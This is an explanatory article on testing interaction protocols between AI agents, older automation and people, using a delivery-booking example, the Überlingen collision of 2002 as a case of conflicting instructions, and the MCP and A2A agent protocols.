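# Testing interaction protocols for AI systems that act alongside other systems or humans

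## What an interaction protocol is and what it means to test one

An interaction protocol is the set of rules for how an AI system and the machines or people around it exchange messages, divide work, give way and recover from errors. Computers have relied on such rules for as long as they have exchanged data over networks. AI systems need them because many are now agents, which take actions such as calling software tools or driving a vehicle, and those actions interact with the actions of other agents, older automation and people. Testing an interaction protocol means finding out whether the rules are sound and whether the parties follow them when they operate together.

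A customer asks her shopping agent to have a table delivered to her flat on Thursday. The shopping agent contacts a courier firm's agent, which is run by a different company. The courier's agent offers a price and a time slot, and the shopping agent accepts. An hour later, the customer decides she doesn't want the table. By then the courier's agent may have passed the job to a driver, the driver may have loaded the van, and a message confirming the booking may still be on its way. What happens next depends largely on what the two companies agreed beforehand about cancellations.

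### The parts of a protocol

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) describes a protocol as a set of roles, the messages those roles exchange, and the conditions under which the holder of a role may send each message. Different programs can fill the same role; for example, any courier's agent should be able to take the courier's part. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol as specifying the format, sequence and meaning of messages, and notes that many protocols also include procedures for handling errors.

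The permitted order of actions matters most when someone changes their mind. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026), which proposes a language for writing protocols, gives an example much like the purchase above. A buyer asks for a quotation, the seller quotes a price, the buyer accepts or rejects, the seller instructs a shipper, and the shipper delivers. One line of the protocol forbids the buyer to both accept and reject the same purchase. Another declares rejection and delivery incompatible. Without the first line, the buyer could accept, the seller could instruct the shipper, and the buyer could then reject just as the shipper delivers. Both actions would succeed because each party's rules only stop it from contradicting itself, and the purchase would be recorded as both rejected and delivered.

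With the line restored, the clash cannot happen, because the shipper needs an address before it can deliver, only acceptance supplies the address, and a buyer who has accepted can no longer reject. But this also means the customer cannot change her mind after accepting. A designer who wants to let her cancel has to add a message for it and decide when it stops counting. For example, a cancellation might count until the driver collects the table, with the courier's agent deciding whether that has happened.

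In the protocol language that *Kiko* (2026) uses, the rules state what a sender must know, and must not yet know, before it may send a given message. For example, a courier cannot quote for an item that nobody has named. The parties may send messages in any order that meets these conditions, which gives them more freedom than a fixed list of steps would.

The meaning of a message often includes time limits. For Chopra and colleagues, a buyer's acceptance commits the buyer to pay by one deadline if the seller delivers by another. Without the deadlines, neither side could ever say that the other had failed to deliver or pay.

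A protocol can also specify whose choice prevails when agents conflict. In the *Langshaw* purchase, the buyer and the seller may both name the item and the price, but the buyer has priority on the item and the seller on the price. If each tries to set both at the same moment, both attempts fail because each outranks the other on one point. Only the buyer may give the address. Authority to act involves more than this ranking. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool description can specify what the tool does and how to call it without settling whether a particular call is authorised. Similarly, the courier's agent may receive a flawless cancellation and still need to know whether the sender has the right to cancel for this customer.

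The last element is recovery. Chopra and colleagues assume that the network delivers only messages somebody sent. They assume little else, so messages may be lost or arrive out of order. A cancellation can therefore reach the courier before the booking it cancels. If the shopping agent hears nothing and resends its booking, two vans may set out, unless both messages carry the same identifier and the rules require the receiver to treat the second as a repeat.

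### Why separate tests are not enough

Suppose each company tests its own agent against its own specification, the written statement of what the agent must do. The shopping agent is specified to send a cancellation and treat the order as closed if no objection arrives within ten minutes. The courier's agent is specified to act on a cancellation only after a human dispatcher approves it. Both agents pass every test. But if the dispatcher doesn't respond, the shopping agent treats the order as closed and promises the customer a refund, and the table still arrives on Thursday.

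Chopra and colleagues use the term "hidden coupling" for an unwritten agreement about when to send or withhold a message. Agents whose builders share the agreement work well together, but an agent whose builder had only the written protocol fails among them. Chopra and colleagues would require the protocol to state everything that governs the exchange of messages. That ideal is demanding, and probably unreachable when some of the parties are people, but testers can still use it as a guide by looking for whatever each side takes for granted about the other.

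An older and more exact version of this point appears in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which considers two programs that share a buffer with room for b messages. One program puts messages in and the other takes them out. Lamport wants to prove that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. A condition that must hold in every state the system can reach is called an invariant. He attaches an assertion to each step of each program and shows that the program's own steps keep its assertions true. He must also show that no step of the other program can make any of those assertions false. Testing each agent alone corresponds, at best, to the first part of the proof.

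*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) compares people working with machines to musicians playing a duet. Even if both players know the score perfectly, they still have to coordinate with each other, and according to the paper, one party can give only if the other can take. The duet is only an analogy, but aviation provides a real case in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, where the crews had conflicting instructions from two sources.

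### What the different tests ask

People use "we tested it" to describe several different activities. The table lists each one with a fault from the delivery case that it could reveal.

| Question | Name | What the tester examines | A fault it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right protocol for the job? | Validation | The rules, together with the people who will depend on them | The customer cannot cancel after accepting |
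| Does the design have the stated properties? | Verification | The specification, or a model of it | Some order of events lets rejection and delivery both succeed |
| Does one implementation follow the specification? | Conformance testing | One agent, facing a test program | The courier's agent ignores a valid cancellation |
| Do separately built implementations work together? | Interoperability testing | Two or more agents exchanging real messages | The agents put the end of Wednesday in different time zones |
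| Do people and learned systems keep to the protocol in use? | Trials, rehearsal and monitoring | The whole arrangement at work | The driver never sees the cancellation on his screen |

The names vary a little between fields. NASA's systems engineering handbook, like the table, reserves "validation" for checking whether engineers are building the right product for its users. But it also uses "verification" for proving that a finished product conforms to its requirements, which includes much of what telecommunications engineers call conformance testing. The narrower use, in which verification concerns the design, helps here because failures commonly come from faithful implementations of faulty designs. A design can also pass verification and still be wrong for its users, as the *Langshaw* purchase would be for a shop whose customers expect to be able to cancel.

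Conformance and interoperability tests miss different things. In a conformance test, the test program controls the sequence and contents of the messages that reach the implementation, according to *Conformance Testing*, guidance from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The program can therefore send invalid messages and check the response. For example, a tester can cancel a booking that never existed, or cancel one twice. Interoperability tests lack this control because both sides are real products. ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* states that such tests cannot deliberately provoke protocol errors. Two agents may book and cancel a hundred deliveries together without fault, then fail at the first garbled message. Conformance tests measure an implementation against its specification, so they cannot test anything the specification leaves out, as it did the ten minutes and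 the dispatcher.

A standard can also be validated while it is still being written. ETSI holds events at which companies connect their early implementations of draft standards, and the committee uses the problems they find to correct the text.

The last row of the table calls for several methods because neither a person nor a trained model is guaranteed to do what the specification requires. A dispatcher under pressure may skip a step, and a model may follow an instruction in most conversations but drop it in a long one. Finding out how often such failures happen requires observing the people and systems in conditions close to the real ones.

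### Safety and liveness

Verification checks a protocol against properties, which Lamport's paper divided into two classes that engineers still use. A safety property requires that something bad never happens in any run of the protocol, such as a purchase being both cancelled and delivered. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every delivery request getting a confirmation or a refusal. A protocol needs both, because a courier's agent that never answers anybody would satisfy this safety property but violate the liveness property.

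In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define the distinction between safety and liveness precisely. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that ends up in P. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The courier holds the table until the customer confirms" combines the safety property that the courier never releases the table before a confirmation with the liveness property that a confirmation eventually comes.

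A test produces a finite trace, the record of messages and actions in one run. A single trace can reveal a breach of a safety property, but no finite trace can reveal a breach of a liveness property, since the missing confirmation might arrive just after the tester stops watching. In practice, testers can avoid this problem by setting a time limit. If the states include a clock, "the courier answers within sixty seconds" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, and a trace that reaches sixty-one seconds without an answer can refute it.

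Proofs of liveness also rest on assumptions. The purchase in *Langshaw* counts as complete when it ends in a rejection or a delivery, and the check looks for any path that runs out of permitted actions before reaching either. The check assumes that the parties keep acting while they can, so it does not detect a courier who leaves the table in the depot. Detecting that failure requires a deadline.

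Testing cannot establish that a safety property holds in every run, except in the smallest systems. As Lamport explained in 1977, programs that run side by side have an enormous number of possible orders of execution. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents in more than five trillion. A tester sees a few thousand of these orders, mostly ordinary ones, but the fault may occur only in the one where the rejection and the delivery coincide.

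### From declared meaning to free text

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of messages between agents long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose, such as ask or tell. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began work as a standards body in 1996, later produced its own language and, as *FASTRIC* (2025) recounts, specified whole protocols as sequence diagrams. One of these was the contract net, in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to a bidder. Both languages defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard criticism that agents cannot see each other's internal states. Many later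 designers preferred to define a message by its public effect, such as the commitment it creates, which an outsider can check from the trace.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that senders declared their intent in the older languages, whereas with language models the receiver infers it from natural dialogue. The two protocols most popular with developers are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Both leave much of the meaning to the model's interpretation, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025). *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a flight booking. The message is well formed and any program that knows the protocol can parse it, but nothing in the protocol checks that the two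 agents mean the same thing by the task or by "New York". Similarly, if our customer's agent wrote "hold off on Thursday", it could mean a cancellation, a postponement or a request to wait for further word, and a test of the message's format would pass it whichever was meant.

An agent that reads free text can handle requests that no designer foresaw. *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, suggests a controlled vocabulary for exchanges between agents and a way to confirm intent. A plausible compromise is to let agents discuss in free text but require a fixed message, with an explicit confirmation, for any action that transfers money or moves a vehicle.

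Behaviour also varies between runs. Sander and colleagues note that minor changes to a prompt can produce entirely different outputs, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that mishandles one cancellation in a hundred has about an 82 per cent chance of passing twenty independent trials in a row. It takes roughly 300 clean trials to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a hundred.

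An older design can limit some of this. Chopra and colleagues split an agent into a reasoner, which decides what to do, and a filter, which compares each outgoing message with the history of the exchange and discards any that the protocol does not permit at that point. Even if the reasoner is a language model, the filter can be ordinary code and tested as such. It will block an acceptance that comes before any offer, but it cannot check whether the customer wanted to accept.

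Finally, designers may not know in advance which partners their system will have. Under A2A, agents publish their capabilities without having to reveal their plans, tools or prompts. Xiong and colleagues understand why companies want this opacity, but note that it makes faults harder to diagnose, behaviour harder to verify and liability harder to assign. A courier firm that opens its agent to the public cannot test interoperability with agents that nobody has built yet, but it can test with as varied a set of partners as it can find and publish what its agent assumes about them.

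## How an incomplete protocol led to the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. Both crews were descending when the planes collided. The Boeing's crew were following an instruction from their collision avoidance computer. The Tupolev's crew were following an air traffic controller's order, although the matching computer on their plane was instructing them to climb.

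These computers ran the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows fixed rules and involves no machine learning. The collision is still an excellent case for anyone testing interaction protocols, because few interaction failures have left such detailed records. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), draws on voice and flight recordings from both aircraft, radar data, radio traffic, the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer and four interviews with the controller.

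### How TCAS works

TCAS relies on the transponder, a radio device that aircraft already carry so that ground radar can identify them. The TCAS unit on one aircraft sends an interrogation signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. From these replies, TCAS works out each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed. It can track aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below. It needs no equipment on the ground, so it can still work when air traffic control has failed.

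Every second, TCAS recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest, roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory if this time falls below 48 seconds and the aircraft are due to pass too close in height. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to act, but should not manoeuvre yet. Below 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots how to change their vertical speed, for example by climbing or descending. At Überlingen, the resolution advisories came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, so they had about 36 seconds left.

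When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. To keep the flight paths from crossing, they normally send the lower aircraft down. The Boeing was only about 50 feet lower, but because of that small difference its crew was told to descend and the other crew to climb.

Pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the accident's lessons, the designers of TCAS expected a crew to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking the controller first. Training guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, was slightly less demanding. Pilots were to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate at about a quarter of the rate of free fall,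 which would bring them to 1,500 feet a minute about three seconds later. If the first advisory doesn't produce enough separation, TCAS can strengthen it to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse its direction.

### The last minute

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet and approaching each other at right angles. They were over Germany, which had delegated control of that airspace to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. The one controller on duty there was moving between two workstations because a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen airport, and he hadn't noticed that the Tupolev and the Boeing were on course to meet. The BFU calculated that he needed to order a descent by 21:33:49 (UTC, two hours behind local time) to keep them properly separated.

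The Tupolev's crew had spotted the Boeing on their TCAS display shortly after 21:33 and were discussing where it was. On the Boeing, the copilot handed control to the captain at 21:34:30 and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. Twelve seconds later, both crews heard "traffic, traffic".

At 21:34:49 the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. His message lasted almost eight seconds. Before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU considers to have been in command, had told the pilot flying to descend.

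At 21:34:56 the controller finished speaking and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward. At the same moment, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb, climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, objected at 21:34:59 that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor, referring to the controller, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled the control column back, and for a moment the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU thinks he was adjusting the rate of descent, but says he may instead have been reacting late to TCAS or to the copilot.

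A second later, the controller repeated his order because nobody had acknowledged the first one. This ended the discussion, and the instructor confirmed the descent. The controller then told the crew there was traffic at their two o'clock, at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was at their ten o'clock and had already begun to descend. The instructor searched the sky to the right and found nothing.

At 21:35:10 the Boeing's TCAS called for a faster descent, and the captain complied. At 21:35:19 the crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and gone back to the other workstation. He didn't hear the report because the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency at the same time.

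At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS issued an "increase climb" command, and the copilot again pointed out that the instruction was to climb. The two aircraft were now descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart vertically. They collided at 21:35:32, which was 43 seconds after the controller began his first order.

No one involved had all the relevant information. The Tupolev's crew had instructions from both the controller and TCAS and could see the Boeing's lights, but in darkness they couldn't judge its height or path by eye. Their TCAS did not explicitly tell them that the Boeing's crew had an instruction to descend. They could have inferred this from their own "climb" instruction if they had known that the two units coordinate and had thought of it in the few seconds available. The Boeing's crew had good reason to expect the Tupolev to climb, and the BFU could not establish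 whether they watched its descent on their display. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. His radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds, so the Boeing's descent became visible to him only at 21:35:24, and by then he was looking at the Airbus.

### Two crews with different instructions

The Boeing operator's manual required the crew to begin the manoeuvre immediately after a resolution advisory and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and it was absolutely clear that they did not need to change course. They had to report the advisory to the controller as soon as practicable. The captain had practised all this in a simulator a week before the accident.

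The Tupolev's manual was harder to follow. One passage described visual observation and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A table of responses to advisories presented them as recommendations. The manual stated which warning should prevail if TCAS and the ground proximity warning sounded together, but it had no such rule for conflicts between TCAS and the controller. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had called for a climb, the crew could not satisfy both the passage on controllers' instructions and the prohibition.

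The Tupolev's two pilots had little experience to help them settle the question. Their operator had no simulator with TCAS, and neither pilot had ever followed a real resolution advisory. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so they used it only on certain flights abroad. In 2002 the commander had made twelve such flights and the instructor four.

Guidance from outside the airline was also confusing. ICAO told pilots in its procedures that nothing should prevent them from using their best judgement to resolve a conflict. Its clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, but a later chapter required pilots to follow an advisory even if it contradicted the controller.

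The FAA traces this ambiguity back decades. A 1978 concept for an earlier collision avoidance system described it as a backup to air traffic control that must not interfere with it. At a congressional hearing in 1992, the US pilots' union asked instead for a last resort that pilots would be obliged to obey. A crew that thinks of TCAS as a backup might reasonably wait for the controller to fail before relying on it, while a crew that thinks of it as a last resort will assume that the controller has already failed, because otherwise the advisory would not have sounded.

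The BFU argues firmly for the second view. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when other protection has failed or is not working well enough, and checking with the controller could use up the time left for the manoeuvre. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but adds that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. The controller can see traffic that the crew cannot, which is the best argument for following him. This helped little at Überlingen, because the controller's picture was several seconds old and he gave the crew the wrong position for the Boeing.

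Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision on its own. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The failure came from the composition of the two protocols, meaning that they were joined through a shared component, in this case the Tupolev's crew.

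This kind of fault is easy to miss in tests. If the Tupolev had been 50 feet below the other aircraft, TCAS would probably have told its crew to descend, just as the controller did. The aircraft would have moved apart, and nobody would have found out that the rules didn't specify whom to obey. A test programme could run many encounters like that without a failure. To find the gap, testers would have to arrange for the controller and TCAS to give conflicting instructions.

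### What the controller could not see

An ICAO rule required controllers to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to a resolution advisory. The rule was weak because it depended entirely on the pilot's report. TCAS equipment could send advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

At Überlingen, the controller repeated his order seven seconds after the resolution advisories, while the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after. The BFU considers that delay generally too long, though the crew reported as soon as the radio channel was free. The controller would have learned about the Boeing from an earlier report, but not about the conflicting advice in the Tupolev. Under the rule, pilots reported manoeuvres caused by an advisory. The Tupolev's crew were not making one, so they had nothing to report, even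 though theirs was the aircraft the controller most needed to stop giving orders to.

The systems that should have warned the controller earlier also failed to do so. Technicians were working on Zurich's computers that night, and the work disabled the visual alert that normally marks aircraft on a collision course. The written instructions did not explicitly state that the alert would be unavailable. An audible alert still sounded at 21:35:00, but none of the staff in the room heard it.

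An alert warned the controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe at 21:33:24, 25 seconds before the last moment when an order from Zurich could have kept the aircraft properly separated. Starting at 21:33:36, they tried to phone Zurich eleven times. The technicians had switched off Zurich's main phone system, and a fault in the bypass system kept the Zurich controller busy trying to reach Friedrichshafen. The main system came back at 21:34:37, and Zurich recorded three calls from Karlsruhe in the following minute. The controller answered none of them, very probably because nobody had told him that the phones were working again.

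Karlsruhe could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but its controllers were not allowed to do this for aircraft outside their area without first coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. The broadcast was therefore of little use as a fallback, because it required permission over the channel that had failed. The BFU still thinks the controllers were right to hold back, since a sudden call from a third party would have added to the confusion and might not have reached either aircraft.

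### The investigators' other causes

The gap between TCAS and air traffic control was only one of the causes the BFU identified. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against their TCAS advisory. The underlying causes were the incomplete and contradictory rules on TCAS and two failures by the management of the Swiss air traffic control company. Management had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation through the night, and for years it had tolerated the custom of one controller working while the other rested.

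That night, the second controller left the room at about 21:15, before either of them knew that the delayed Airbus was coming. The controller who stayed was doing the work of several people at two radar screens set to different scales. The BFU concluded that he could not carry out these tasks safely. A second controller might well have noticed the conflict. The BFU is more definite about the visual alert, which it says would have drawn the remaining controller's attention in time for him to give an order that kept TCAS from activating.

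Some of this goes back to how Skyguide, the Swiss company, prepared for the technical work. Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, finds that the BFU offered few insights into the risk assessment that should come before such an upgrade. It also concludes that the Swiss organisations had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similar features. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The Swiss government acknowledged errors and apologised to Russia in the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004).

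Better staffing would have made a conflict between the controller and TCAS less likely, but the rules still had to change so that crews would know what to do when one occurred.

### A near-collision in Japan and the repairs that followed

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo confused the flight numbers of two Japan Air Lines aircraft and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The FAA recounts that the 747's TCAS then instructed the crew to climb, but they kept descending as the controller had ordered. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. The two crews could see each other, and the 747 dived abruptly to pass underneath, seriously injuring nine people on board.

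A crew from another airline in another country had made the same choice, so it is hard to blame Überlingen on the Tupolev's manual alone. Japanese investigators spent months preparing recommendations that pilots should always comply with resolution advisories, and issued them to ICAO a few weeks after the collision.

On 1 October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's Council adopted changes on 13 March 2003, which took effect on 27 November. They strengthened the procedures on following an advisory and never manoeuvring against it, and set a standard for what airlines' operations manuals must contain on TCAS, including training. This closed the priority gap in the written rules. The section on training covers how often pilots actually follow advisories. The BFU evidently thought more was needed, because in May 2004 it asked ICAO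 for uniform and unambiguous rules and for measures, including audits, to ensure that crews responded consistently.

A further repair dealt with what TCAS does when a crew flies against its advisory. The version on both aircraft could already reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. The reversal had to offer more separation than the original advisory and more than 100 feet in total, and the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have damaged pilots' trust in the system. At Überlingen the conditions were not met, and the aircraft descended together with very little height between them. TCAS kept strengthening its original advisories, and the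 height difference shrank when the Boeing's captain obeyed by descending faster.

Engineers had already developed a modification, known as CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol's analysis found that it would have produced a reversal and enough separation, provided that the Boeing's crew followed the new instruction. In June 2008, after extensive validation in Europe and the United States, version 7.1 of TCAS allowed additional reversals for encounters in which one aircraft follows the other up or down. This addressed the assumption that both crews would comply, since TCAS could now do more to recover when one of them didn't. The system still needs the other crew to respond in time. (A later section covers the formal analysis of its successor, ACAS X.)

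In version 7.1, the designers also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had occasionally responded to the old phrase by moving in the wrong direction. The new phrase describes the result the pilot should achieve.

In 2004 the BFU recommended that aircraft automatically send their resolution advisories to air traffic control, which had lacked this information. It also recommended that the Swiss authorities ensure backup phone systems, minimum requirements for conflict alerts, and radar updates at least every eight seconds. With automatic transmission, the controller would learn of an advisory even if the crew ignored it, but he would still need a rule for what to do next. Faster radar updates would help only if he was looking at the right screen.

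### Five kinds of protocol gap

The failures at Überlingen fall into five groups that also apply to other interaction protocols. Real failures often combine several of these. For example, the shopping agent in the previous section, which treated ten minutes of silence as agreement, had both a timing gap and an assumed response.

| Gap | What the protocol fails to settle | Example at Überlingen | How a tester could look for it |
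|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Whose instruction prevails in a conflict | The controller ordered a descent while TCAS called for a climb | Give one party contradictory instructions from two authorised sources |
| Unshared state | How each party learns what it needs to know about the others | The controller could not see the advisories | Change one party's plan and check whether the others find out |
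| Timing | Whether information arrives early enough to act on | The Boeing's report came 16 seconds after the controller repeated his order | Delay messages, or make two arrive together |
| Assumed response | What happens if a party does not act as the design expects | The Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory | Make one party respond late, not at all or in the opposite way |
| Missing recovery | How the parties continue when a safeguard or channel fails | Karlsruhe could not phone Zurich, and could not broadcast a warning without Zurich's agreement | Disable the main channel and its backup together |

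## What protocols for AI agents specify, and how software is tested against them

In 2002, the rules on TCAS were spread across airline manuals, ICAO documents and a manufacturer's guide. MCP and A2A, the agent protocols introduced in the first section, each have a single public specification, and both projects publish software for testing programs against it. Anyone can therefore check which gaps the written rules close and which are left to agent developers.

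### One tool call in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools, which are functions that other programs offer, such as looking up the weather or booking a van. The program that offers the tools is called a server, and the program that contacts it for the language model is called a client. Versions of MCP are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

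Suppose the courier firm from the first section runs an MCP server with a tool called `book_delivery`. Under earlier versions of the protocol, the shopping agent's client and the server would have agreed on a version in a handshake, then shared a session. The July release removed both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now includes its protocol version, the client's identity and a list of what the client can do. If the server doesn't support that version, it replies with the versions it does support, and the client can try again with one of those. A client can also ask a server for its supported versions in advance, and every server must be able to supply them.

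The client first requests a list of tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains, each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The client passes the list to the language model, which decides whether any of the tools suits the customer's request. If the model chooses `book_delivery`, it fills in the arguments and the client sends a message like this one:

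```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_delivery",
    "arguments": { "item": "table", "day": "2026-12-03" }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A real message would also contain the version and client details.

The server must validate the arguments and control who has access. If the call succeeds, the server returns a result marked "complete", with text for the model to read and perhaps structured data for other programs. The client passes the result to the model, which can then tell the customer that she has a booking.

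The server can report errors in two ways. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. A delivery date in the past produces a tool execution error with an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so it can correct the date and try again.

If the server needs more information, such as which floor the customer lives on, it replies that it requires input. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again under a new `id`, with the answer attached.

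Without sessions, a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call with the next. To keep track of a booking, it returns an identifier that the model must supply in later calls. According to the release announcement, this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. But a model that supplies the wrong identifier could cancel somebody else's booking. Under MCP's guidance, a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller has authority over the booking.

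### One task in A2A

A tool call suits a job with a quick answer, but delivering a table takes days, and the courier's agent may have questions along the way. A2A represents such a job as a task with an identifier and a state that changes as the work proceeds. The A2A specification lists 1.0.0 as its latest release.

The shopping agent first fetches the courier's agent card, a file at a standard web address that describes the courier's agent. The card lists the ways to reach the agent and the protocol version for each. The shopping agent chooses one of these options and sends a message requesting the delivery. The courier's agent may answer a simple question, such as one about opening hours, with a plain message. For a delivery, it creates a task and returns the task's identifier.

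The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, counts nine task states in version 1.0. One is a placeholder for an unspecified state. The table defines the other eight, based partly on Google Cloud's *REST Resource*.

| State | What it means | What the shopping agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The courier's agent has received the task | Wait, check again or try to cancel |
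| Working | The courier's agent is acting on it | Wait, check again or try to cancel |
| Input required | The agent needs more from the user | Send the answer in a new message |
| Authentication required | The agent needs credentials | Supply them, if the customer agrees |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | Read the result |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error | Decide whether to start a new task |
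| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | Tell the customer |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to perform it | Find another courier |

In the simplest case, the task moves from submitted to working to completed. If the courier's agent doesn't know the floor, the task goes from working to input required, and back to working when the answer arrives. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are terminal states, which the task can't leave.

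The shopping agent can cancel by sending a CancelTask request with the task's identifier. The courier's agent then returns the task with its new state, or an error if the task can no longer be cancelled. So A2A has a message for cancelling and a way to refuse it, which the purchase in *Langshaw* lacked. The courier firm still decides when cancellation stops being possible.

An agent may reject a task at the start or at any later point when it determines that it can't or won't proceed. So a shopping agent that sees "working" and tells the customer that her delivery is certain has promised more than the courier's agent has. The state definitions also set no time limit. A task could stay in "working" for a month without contradicting them, so anyone who needs an answer by Wednesday has to set that deadline separately.

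### MUST, SHOULD, MAY and silence

Both specifications use certain words in capitals to show how binding each rule is. The convention comes from RFC 2119, a 1997 document by the engineers who write the internet's standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a rule that a developer may break for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

The MCP specification contains many mandatory, recommended and optional rules. A server that offers tools MUST respond to a request for the list. It SHOULD return the tools in the same order each time, which lets clients reuse earlier work, but a server that changes the order still conforms. It MAY return an empty list. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every implementation to support the basic messages, the rules on versions and the message patterns, and lets developers choose which other parts of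 the protocol to support.

A safety rule can sit at any of these levels. Under MCP's specification, a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Because these are only recommendations, a client that books and pays for deliveries without asking anyone can still conform to MCP if its developer had a good reason, and the specification doesn't assign anyone to judge that reason.

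When a specification explicitly permits a behaviour instead of leaving it unmentioned, developers of other programs can prepare for it. MCP states that a server MAY reply to a tool call with a request for input, so client developers know that such a reply can arrive and what it will look like. RFC 2119 also requires a program that leaves out an optional feature to be prepared to work with one that includes it. If the specification had never mentioned these replies, a server could still send them without breaking a rule, but client developers would have had no reason to handle them.

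A protocol can also define what missing information means. Every A2A client has to put its protocol version in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a missing header means version 0.3. A developer might well assume it means the latest version, and the Foundation estimates that people lose a day to this detail. The Foundation also notes that the names of the operations and states changed between those versions, which is why the wrong assumption matters.

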